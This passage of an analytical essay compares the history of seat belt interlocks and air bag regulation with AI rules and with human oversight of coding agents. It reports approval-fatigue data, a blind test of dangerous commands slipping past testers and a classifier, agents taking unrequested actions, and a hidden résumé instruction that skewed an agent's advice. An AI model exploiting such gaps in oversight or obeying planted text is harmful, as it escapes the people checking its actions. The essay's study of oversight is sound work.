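The 1974 law limited what NHTSA could require, but carmakers could still install longer warnings voluntarily. In Europe, the crash-test program Euro NCAP began awarding points for reminders in 2002, which gave carmakers a reason to install them. In 2012 Congress repealed the eight-second limit and let carmakers use belt interlocks to meet certain safety standards. According to Automotive Fleet's *Study finds gearshift interlocks bolster seat belt use*, General Motors offered 2015 fleet vehicles with an interlock that kept the car in park until the front occupants buckled up.

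IIHS researchers then compared modern reminders with interlocks. Kidd and Singer (2019), in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, recruited 49 drivers who had recently received a seat belt ticket and admitted that they did not always buckle up. Each driver used two cars, for one week each. The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier study of a gearshift interlock.

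According to eDriving, three systems each increased belt use by 30 to 34 percent compared with an intermittent seven-second reminder: a reminder that sounded continuously for 100 seconds, one that never stopped, and an interlock that held the car's speed down. The gearshift interlock increased it by only 16 percent. These are relative gains, so a 34 percent increase would take a driver who buckled up on 60 trips out of 100 to about 80. The researchers calculated that such an increase in every American vehicle would save 1,489 lives a year.

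Kidd had expected the interlocks to do better. His explanation is that many part-time belt users forget to buckle up, so a long reminder is enough for them, while people who strongly dislike belts find a way around an interlock. But the participants, like the renters in Fayetteville, were driving someone else's car for a short time, so we can't tell from the trial how many owners would eventually disable either device.

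An interlock can also interrupt people who need no reminding. In the gearshift study, 16 participants said they always wore a belt, and the interlock stopped all of them at first because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling. An AI agent's approval prompt can interrupt careful users in the same way. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that more than 80 percent of participants favored stronger reminders, but only 32 percent favored an ignition interlock.

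Drivers seem to accept much longer warnings now than they did in 1974. About 93 percent of 2022-model vehicles had an audible front-seat warning that lasted at least 90 seconds, although federal rules required only four seconds. A likely reason is that far fewer people hear them. A long buzzer annoyed most drivers when few wore belts, but today it sounds mainly for the one in ten who hasn't buckled up.

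Public ratings also pushed carmakers to improve their seat belt reminders. IIHS began rating reminders in 2022, when 17 percent of the models it tested earned a good rating. Among 2024 models, the share was 62 percent, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders vastly improved by automakers* (2024).

### The new American rule

In January 2025 NHTSA replaced the short warning with a two-step warning for the driver and front passenger, set out in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025). If either is unbelted when someone starts the car, a sound plays for about 30 seconds. Once the car reaches 10 kilometers an hour (about 6 mph), a sound plays until that person buckles up. A driver who is only warming up the engine therefore hears just the brief reminder.

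The rear-seat requirements are milder. A display shows the driver rear belt use for at least 60 seconds at the start of a trip, and a warning sounds if a rear passenger unbuckles during the trip. NHTSA expects the rear warnings to raise belt use by 3 to 5 percentage points among people aged 11 and over.

NHTSA wrote that a good seat belt warning must be noticeable enough to motivate people but not so intrusive that they try to disable it. It originally set deadlines of September 1, 2026 for front-seat warnings and September 1, 2027 for rear-seat warnings. Carmakers objected that they normally need 24 to 36 months to test new software on one model, and that the rule gave them 15 months for all their models.

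NHTSA's interim rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (April 2026) moved both deadlines to September 1, 2028. During the original rulemaking, safety groups had argued that one year was enough for the rear seats and that delay would lead to more deaths. NHTSA concluded that the extension would benefit society overall, but said it could not quantify the costs or benefits.

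### Speed assistance that drivers can switch off

Europe is now trying a similar approach to speeding. Intelligent speed assistance uses a camera, digital maps or both to identify the speed limit. If the driver exceeds it, the system gives a warning or slows the car. FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026) notes that the European Union has required it in all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. EU rules let drivers switch it off.

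Surveys disagree about how many do:

- In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 16 percent did not use speed assistance continuously, according to Trans.info.
- In a British survey, Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, 10.9 percent of respondents said they had switched it off.
- Among 1,584 British car owners whom the consumer group Which? surveyed in January 2025, it was the safety feature that drivers disabled most often, ahead of lane keeping at 42 percent. That figure includes people who turn a feature off only some of the time.

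The range, from about one in ten to more than four in ten, is too wide to settle on a single rate. The questions, drivers and vehicles differed between surveys. All three surveys also rely on drivers' own reports, and the history of self-reported belt use is a reason for caution.

One reason to switch the system off is that it can make errors, such as reading a speed-limit sign meant for a parallel road. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, warns that repeated mistakes may lead drivers to stop using it, according to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them*. Official tests measure accuracy over the distance driven, whereas Thatcham checks accuracy at each change of limit. If a car was right for 95 kilometers of motorway and wrong at every change over the next five, the driver would remember the mistakes, even though the system would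 be 95 percent accurate by distance.

The German survey also suggests that how often a feature interrupts drivers affects whether they use it. Fifty-six percent of the truck drivers did not use lane keeping regularly. The German Road Safety Council, which ran the survey, blames a lack of training, since 32 percent of drivers had received no instruction. But belt use in 1974 cars with the interlock was about the same whether or not drivers had received instructions, which gives little support to that explanation. Lane keeping may tug at the wheel many times on one trip, whereas automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash seems imminent, and only 5 percent of the same drivers did not keep it on continuously.

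## Documents on industry opposition, from air bags to the EU AI Act

The interlock that many American drivers disconnected came out of negotiations between carmakers and the Nixon administration. The carmakers wanted more time before they had to install air bags, and officials agreed to accept interlocks in the meantime. Memos, court testimony and a White House tape record how this happened.

Documents like these can show what officials did after hearing from a company, but not what they would have done if the company had said nothing. They are also incomplete, because companies file their public arguments with regulators but rarely publish what they say in private.

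In *Safety Sells*, Albaum (2005) tells the history of the air bag using government files, testimony and interviews with people on both sides. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for air bags, and IIHS, which also wanted them, supported the book. The memos the book quotes are therefore better evidence than its judgments about motives.

### The Oval Office meeting of April 1971

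In March 1971 NHTSA ordered passive restraints for the front seats of all new cars from August 15, 1973. At the time, that mostly meant air bags. Chrysler, Ford and American Motors challenged the rule in court, while General Motors asked for changes to the crash tests.

On April 27, 1971, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met with President Nixon and his adviser John Ehrlichman for 35 minutes. Nixon secretly taped the meeting. According to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*, archivists transcribed the tape because a court ordered them to in a lawsuit against General Motors. They authenticated the transcript in 1984.

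PBS's *rollover* reproduces the transcript. Nixon began by calling his views "extremely pro-business". Iacocca then argued mainly about cost, saying that safety equipment already added $150 to the price of a car and that the coming rules would add another $250. He predicted that inflation, pollution rules and safety rules would together raise the price of the Pinto, Ford's cheapest model, from $1,919 to nearly $3,000 by 1975, and that Japanese companies with lower wages would take its customers. He had already asked transportation officials, "Would you guys cool it a little bit?"

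Iacocca also questioned whether air bags were ready. He said Ford had removed the explosive charge from its test cars because nobody at the company would volunteer to drive one with the charge in place.

Nixon promised to look into the matter and said he would not judge it until he had heard the other side. Ehrlichman suggested that the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, could suspend its order. The archivists could not make out many of Nixon's remarks about air bags, so the tape alone does not prove the meeting changed anything.

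### From the meeting to the interlock

Ehrlichman testified in 1994 that Nixon had told him to order the transportation secretary, John Volpe, to stop the air bag rules. Volpe objected and wrote to Nixon by hand, asking him to reconsider. Nixon then met the chairman of General Motors and told Volpe that the decision was final.

A memo of August 9, 1971 supports this testimony, which was given 23 years after the event and is not strong evidence by itself. In the memo, Peter Flanigan, another presidential assistant, reminded Nixon that he and Ehrlichman had told Volpe of the president's wish "that no action be taken making airbags mandatory".

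Officials then negotiated a new rule with the carmakers. The rule, published in October 1971, postponed the passive restraint requirement by two years, to August 15, 1975, and let companies install interlocks until then. Flanigan assured Nixon that the carmakers found the rule "entirely acceptable" but would say in public that they would have preferred a later date.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a member of Congress later claimed that Ehrlichman had ordered the government to accept the interlock. Albaum found no document to support this. Ford had repeatedly promoted the interlock, but several other companies had suggested it to NHTSA in 1970, and neither Ford executive mentions it in the audible parts of the tape. General Motors and Chrysler opposed the interlock because they doubted its reliability, though they welcomed the delay. Nader had tried to obtain the White House correspondence,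 but a court refused to release it in January 1972.

In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled in the carmakers' lawsuit that NHTSA could require technology that companies had not yet fully developed. But it sent the rule back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same results. General Motors had raised this problem in 1971, and NHTSA had admitted that the dummy had shortcomings.

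### The repeal of 1981

The requirement changed several more times. In January 1977 Transportation Secretary William Coleman persuaded Ford and General Motors to build a total of 440,000 cars with air bags. His successor, Brock Adams, instead ordered passive restraints phased into all new cars, starting with some 1982 models, and the companies abandoned the voluntary program. According to an abstract from NCJRS, a US government research library, General Motors had by then joined the rest of the industry in fighting the requirement. In 1971, however, Flanigan had told Nixon that the company basically said it could comply.

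By 1981 car sales had slumped and 200,000 American car workers were unemployed. The new Reagan administration proposed to delay the rule by a year, although the Department of Transportation estimated that the delay would cause 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries. The three largest American carmakers supported the delay and asked the government to reconsider or drop the whole requirement.

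In October Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA, repealed the rule. Carmakers now planned to meet it with automatic belts in 99 percent of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts. Peck argued that people might use them no more than ordinary belts, in which case the rule would cost about $1 billion a year and achieve little. General Motors and Chrysler had made the same argument to NHTSA earlier that year. Three of Peck's senior staff later said they had disagreed with the repeal.

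Joan Claybrook of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that this reasoning let carmakers defeat a rule by choosing the worst way to comply. William Nordhaus, an economist whose study insurers had paid for, estimated that a general rollback would have a net cost of about $4.5 billion. His figure depended on 60 percent of people using automatic belts, whereas NHTSA thought use could range from 15 to 60 percent.

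The insurance company State Farm challenged the repeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, from a later case, describes the two faults the Court found. NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags if automatic belts were of little use, and it had failed to explain why detachable automatic belts would be of little use. A detachable belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so it could protect people who forget to buckle up.

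The Court accepted that NHTSA could consider costs, and that uncertainty could justify dropping a rule if the agency explained its reasons. The ruling forced the government to decide again, but it did not require air bags.

### The Dole rule of 1984

Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, announced that decision on July 11, 1984. Carmakers had to install automatic protection for the driver and front passenger in 10 percent of cars built after September 1, 1986, 25 percent the next year, 40 percent the year after that, and every car from September 1, 1989. They could use air bags, automatic belts or padded interiors that met the crash test. During the first three years, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars.

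The government would cancel the requirement if, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the American population had passed suitable laws on wearing seat belts. Because the threshold was based on population, the 16 most populous states would have been enough. Some popular accounts wrongly give the threshold as two-thirds of the states, which would have been 34.

A law counted only if it met these conditions:

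- Front-seat occupants had to wear three-point belts, with exceptions only for medical reasons.
- Each violation carried a penalty of at least $25.
- Courts could reduce the damages that an unbelted crash victim received.
- The state ran an education program and evaluated the law.
- The law took effect by September 1, 1989.

The rule offered to exchange a maker mandate for user mandates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimated what each would achieve, compared with belt use of 12.5 percent at the time:

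| Measure | Extra lives saved per year | Added price per car |
|---|---|---|
| Air bags in all cars, with 12.5% of people also wearing lap belts | 4,410–8,960 | $320 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 20% use | 520–980 | $40 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 70% use | 5,030–7,510 | $40 |
| Belt laws for two-thirds of the population, 40% use | 1,900–2,410 | None |
| Belt laws for two-thirds of the population, 70% use | 3,970–5,030 | None |

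By these estimates, belt laws covering two-thirds of the population would save fewer lives than air bags, even if 70 percent of people wore belts. But the laws would work immediately in every car with belts, while air bags would take many years to spread through the cars on the road.

### Carmakers campaign for belt laws

The rule gave carmakers a financial reason to support state seat belt laws. If enough states made people wear the belts that cars already had, the companies would not have to install anything new. They founded Traffic Safety Now, which lobbied state legislatures across the country.

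Insurers and safety groups wanted both belt laws and automatic protection. They called the cancellation clause a "trapdoor" and lobbied for belt laws that would not meet Dole's conditions. California's law, for example, contained a "poison pill" that would revoke it if the federal government counted it toward the threshold. State Farm's law firm introduced the idea in the negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *$36 Million Buys Clout in the Capitol* reported that an association of California insurers spent more than $280,000 in the first half of 1985 on its successful campaign for the law.

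Other states' laws also missed the conditions. New Jersey set a maximum fine of $20, and Illinois barred courts from reducing the damages of unbelted victims. Missouri chose a $5 penalty, according to LSU Law. The D.C. Circuit judges noted in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company, et al., Petitioners, v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986) that 20 states with 60 percent of the population had passed belt laws, but that apparently none of these laws qualified. They declined to rule on the provision for rescinding the automatic restraint requirement because it would probably never take effect.

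They were right, and the requirement for automatic protection took full effect in 1989. The carmakers had helped pass many belt laws without getting the exemption they wanted. Traffic Safety Now continued until 1992, by which time 93 percent of Americans lived under a belt law, as the Transportation Research Board reports. The chance of an exemption had ended three years earlier, so escaping the rule can't have been the industry's only reason for supporting the campaign.

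Albaum considers Dole's decision probably the greatest force behind the change in opinion on belt laws. The timing supports this, since 16 states had passed such laws by November 1985. But New York's legislature had acted before Dole announced the rule, and 47 states already required child restraints, so some states would probably have passed belt laws anyway. Insurers were also lobbying for the laws, so carmakers can't be given all the credit.

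The fight over the trapdoor may also have weakened the laws. Albaum blames the efforts of insurers and safety groups for limiting most of the laws to secondary enforcement. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dole's conditions did not mention the type of enforcement, and legislators had other reasons for choosing secondary enforcement, including the fear of police harassment.

### Carmakers turn to air bags

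In 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to keep accepting cars that had an air bag for the driver but only an ordinary belt for the passenger. Ford said it still had to deal with the danger passenger air bags posed to children, and promised to put driver air bags in many cars if it got more time. IIHS supported the request. Claybrook suspected that Ford was exaggerating the difficulties to protect its profits, but NHTSA agreed in March 1987 to accept such cars until September 1993.

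Air bags sold slowly at first. By February 1987 Ford had sold only 749 of its compact Tempo and Topaz cars with air bags, an $815 option. Dealers had to order these cars specially, and many seemed to dislike them.

In May 1988 Iacocca, by then the head of Chrysler, announced that the company would make driver air bags standard equipment. Four years earlier, he had repeated his opposition to them in his autobiography. Chrysler's advertisements asked, "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" In March 1990 two Chryslers with air bags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away. Chrysler promoted the story in a large television campaign.

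In the 1990 model year, 27 percent of new cars had driver air bags. By 1995 nearly all did. The American rule can't fully explain this, because carmakers could have met it with cheaper automatic belts. Buyers preferred air bags, and in Europe air bags spread in the 1990s without any requirement. But demand grew only after the American rule and some government purchases had kept the technology from being abandoned. In 1981 air bag suppliers were close to disappearing for lack of orders.

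### How much of the industry's case was right?

Ford claimed in a 1971 newspaper advertisement that air bags were no more effective than seat belts when people wore them. NHTSA replied that tests showed air bags to be safer, but its own 1984 analysis supports Ford. NHTSA estimated that a lap and shoulder belt reduces deaths by 40 to 50 percent and an air bag alone by 20 to 40 percent. The case for air bags depended on how few people wore belts, only about one in eight.

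The industry was also right about the danger to children. Researchers working for General Motors reported in 1972 that an air bag could seriously injure or kill a baboon, which they used in place of a small child, if the animal was out of the normal seating position. In 1984 the Department of Transportation acknowledged that it could not rule out such deaths, but expected the benefits to be greater. Passenger air bags killed children and small adults in the 1990s. NHTSA counted more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 from air bags that inflated in low-speed crashes.

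Air bags installed in every car in 1973 would have been cruder than later ones and might have killed children sooner, but they would also have protected millions of people who did not wear belts. A NHTSA analyst estimated in 1971 that the passive restraint standard would save 5,700 lives a year, but doubted that crash tests could predict what would happen on real roads. The documents aren't enough to determine how many more people died, on balance, because of the delay.

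The evidence that the public disliked air bags was weaker than carmakers suggested. In 1972 Chrysler published a survey of 270 couples in which 84 percent preferred seat belts and 3 percent preferred air bags. Before answering, the couples had read a statement that listed many disadvantages of air bags and few of belts. A year earlier, General Motors had surveyed 630 recent car buyers and found that about half preferred air bags, even after hearing the company's price estimates. The General Motors results did not become public until years later.

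People had real worries about air bags, including accidental inflation and the chemical used to inflate them. Many also did not want to pay for them. In a 1986 survey for NHTSA, only a third said they would spend as much on air bags as on a car stereo with a cassette player, which was roughly what the government estimated air bags would cost.

Cost estimates varied enormously. The last column adjusts them for the general rise in consumer prices:

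| Year | Who gave the figure | Price of front air bags | In 1984 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | NHTSA | About $50 | About $130 |
| 1971 | Ford | $100 | About $260 |
| 1977 | Government, for the voluntary program | $100 | About $170 |
| 1981 | General Motors | $1,100 | About $1,260 |
| 1984 | Department of Transportation | $320 | $320 |
| 1984 | Carmakers | $800 | $800 |

Ford's 1971 estimate, made in the same advertisement, was closer to the government's 1984 figure than to the industry's. The estimates differ partly because the government assumed that carmakers would make air bags in large numbers, while few companies were making any in 1981.

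Actual prices do not settle the question. In 1987, Ford temporarily cut the price of its driver air bag from $815 to $295, not far above the government's estimate of $220 for a driver air bag at high volume. But the $815 price reflected very small sales, and the $295 price was a promotion that may not have covered Ford's costs. Once air bags became standard equipment, their cost was included in the price of the car.

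### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including event logs and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said within days that there would be no pause.

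In November 2025 the Commission proposed one. The Digital Omnibus on AI was part of a wider package that also covered privacy, cookies and data sharing. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presented the package as a way to cut compliance costs, with savings of €5 billion by 2029.

Missing technical standards were another reason. The AI Act states many duties in general terms, such as keeping adequate records, and leaves the details to standards that tell companies what to build and how to test it. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies were due to finish the standards in 2025 but were late, so companies faced a deadline without knowing exactly how inspectors would judge them. The vague specification of the crash-test dummy had caused a similar problem in 1972. However, company experts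 help to write the AI standards, so the industry shares some responsibility for the delay.

The Commission first wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. The law the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 set fixed dates instead. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
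|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in eight listed areas, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay left the main duties for the eight listed areas in place (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), which makes it closer to the American postponement of 1971 than to the repeal of 1981. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the Omnibus also simplified some obligations for smaller organizations and added restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

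Critics disagree about whether the changes went too far. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it excessive. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus did not solve this problem, calling its changes "more cosmetic than real".

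The companies asked for a 24-month pause and got 16 months for most high-risk systems. This is consistent with successful lobbying, but the standards were late regardless of the lobbying, and some governments, including Sweden's, had also called for a pause. Private correspondence might show which reason mattered most, though in the air bag case the transcript of one meeting became available only after 13 years and a court order.

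### Lobbying over American AI laws

American companies must report their spending on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The filings list the subjects and bills that lobbyists discussed, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill.

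In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the growing number of state AI bills could burden developers, and proposed relief from state rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in a newspaper article and called for a national transparency rule instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

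Lobbying budgets would have been a poor predictor of that result, because the ban's opponents included child-safety groups and state officials from both parties, whose influence does not appear in AI companies' lobbying filings.

### AI companies that ask for rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had been more cautious about the EU AI Act. Documents released under EU transparency rules show that in 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, should not count as high-risk in itself, even though people could use it for high-risk purposes.

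Critics thought OpenAI supported regulation in principle but resisted it in practice. Its two positions were compatible, since Altman wanted licenses only for models above a certain level of capability. But the American license was still only a proposal, while the European rules were about to become law.

Anthropic went further in September 2025 by endorsing a specific bill, California's SB 53, which the governor signed that month. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. The law's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens that accusation.

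Anthropic said it supported the law because leading developers already published such plans, and a law would stop them from abandoning the practice under competitive pressure. The law therefore required little of Anthropic that it was not already doing, so its support is only weak evidence that it would accept a burdensome rule. Chrysler's enthusiasm for air bags in 1988 is weak evidence for the same kind of reason, since a federal deadline was already approaching.

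## Agent confirmations: usage data and a blind test

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, according to the company's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a quarter of interactive sessions, permission prompts were off from the start.

Users had also approved many commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to cover almost any program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal traffic, too, a "sizable minority" of users had pre-approved every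 command that ran a script in one common programming language. Like the drivers who disconnected their interlocks, these users were getting rid of a repeated nuisance. A narrow rule can still be sensible, such as one that covers only a project's tests.

Broad approvals do contribute to some accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). People write such reports when something goes wrong, so the count doesn't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm.

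### What a 97 percent approval rate means

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most prompts concern harmless actions. Suppose that a share d of prompts deserves refusal, that the user wrongly approves a share m of those, and that the user refuses a share f of the harmless ones. Then

approval rate = (1 − d) × (1 − f) + d × m

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user refuses 3 percent of the harmless ones, the user's approval rate is 96.9 percent if they catch every dangerous command and 97.0 percent if they catch none. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for measuring whether users pay attention to danger.

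Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve an even larger share of requests. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests it judged in a sample of real work. The requests came from a different product, but the result shows that a reviewer can approve nearly every request while still checking them consistently.

The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. A user may reject a harmless plan because it would produce the wrong design. But the rate does show that users read and refuse some requests. Plans may also be easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, points out that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user more information.

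Some users supervise agents without approving each step. In a February study by Anthropic, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let more sessions run on automatic approval. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in. But once approval prompts are off, interrupting is the main way to refuse an action, so some of these interruptions probably replace refusals.

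### The blind test

Anthropic measured attention more directly in a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

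The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
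| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, only about half a percentage point more than the check alone. People refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it missed, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 100 tests. The same commands were probably hard for both to recognize.

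Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's detection rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of the decline could have another cause. People who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, the later group may have contained more careless testers to begin with.

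### How far the laboratory setting could mislead

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, so it had a commercial reason to show that prompts were unnecessary. A different selection of commands could also have produced a smaller gap, since a classifier built to recognize destructive commands should do well on clearly dangerous ones.

Testers had little at stake, since the code was not theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. They may also have assumed that a study would not let them do real damage. Research on web browsers gives some idea of how much this could matter, because people had to make similar decisions in browsers long before they used AI agents.

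A browser shows a full-page warning when a website appears to spread malicious software, seems to imitate another site to steal passwords, or can't prove its identity. The user can leave or click through. In a 2006 laboratory study, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through an identity warning without reading it, and only one could later tell the researchers what it had said. Results like this persuaded many security experts that warnings were useless.

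In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked that belief against 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw in May and June 2013. People clicked through only 9 to 23 percent of the warnings about malicious software and password theft. They clicked through 33.0 percent of identity warnings in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

The differences suggest when people pay attention to warnings. Warnings about malicious sites were nearly always right, while identity warnings often came from harmless mistakes in a website's configuration. Firefox also required three clicks to get past an identity warning and normally remembered the decision, whereas Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on each visit. Akhawe and Felt found evidence that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. Like Chrome's identity warnings, an agent's prompts are frequent,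 easy to dismiss and usually about nothing dangerous.

The same research allows a rough correction for the laboratory setting. In two earlier experiments with similar Firefox identity warnings, 20 to 45 percent of participants heeded the warning on a bank's website. In one of them, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. In real use, 67 percent of users heeded the warning, 1.5 to 3.3 times the laboratory rate. If Anthropic's test understated attention by a factor of 3.3, real users would catch about 45 percent of dangerous commands, half of what the check caught.

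Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the blind test because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode.

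In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests are unlikely to keep anyone safe. But Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, stressed that the check still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision does little damage.

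The check's 11 percent miss rate matters more if agents do more once prompts are gone, which would resemble risk compensation among drivers. People missed 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands and the check missed 11.0 percent, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before the check let through as many as people did. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. That increase is far smaller than eightfold, though completed changes are only a rough guide to how many risky actions an agent attempts.

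### Other studies of people who supervise agents

People did much better in an independent experiment with clearer and fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in a session that took about 11 minutes on average. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. Each participant used one of three permission designs:

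| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Several things could explain the difference between 59.6 and 13.6 percent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. Seven of those deserved refusal, so participants had more reason to keep looking. The actions also differed in kind. When people had to decide on every action themselves, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were traveling. People may have approved some actions because they wanted them done, rather than by mistake.

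Asking less often did not make people more careful in this experiment. In the second design, the model asked the person to approve all seven unrequested actions and only three others. People approved the unrequested ones 46 percent of the time, which limited the value of catching them all. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier itself blocks the action.

Advance rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

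Even an attentive person may not have enough information to spot a problem. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made the claim easy to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a related problem with approvals, where the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

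Software practitioners describe themselves as fairly careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions:

- 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6 percent said they skim them.
- 20.6 percent said they approve by default.
- 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time.
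- 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Nearly half of one group said they read commands carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous one. These were different people in different settings, so the gap does not prove that anyone exaggerated. Some may have, since surveys once overstated seat belt use, but a person can also read a command without understanding what it would do.

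If attention declines with use, asking for confirmation more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model, and the blind test supplies numbers for a simple example. Suppose one system asks about every action, and late in the session its user catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Another asks only about the most suspicious actions, which include 70 percent of the dangerous ones, and its user stays attentive enough to catch 17 percent of those. The second system stops 0.70 × 17 percent, or about 12 percent, of all dangerous actions, more than twice as many as the first. This depends on the user staying attentive, which Yan's result gives reason to doubt.

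### What the automated check misses

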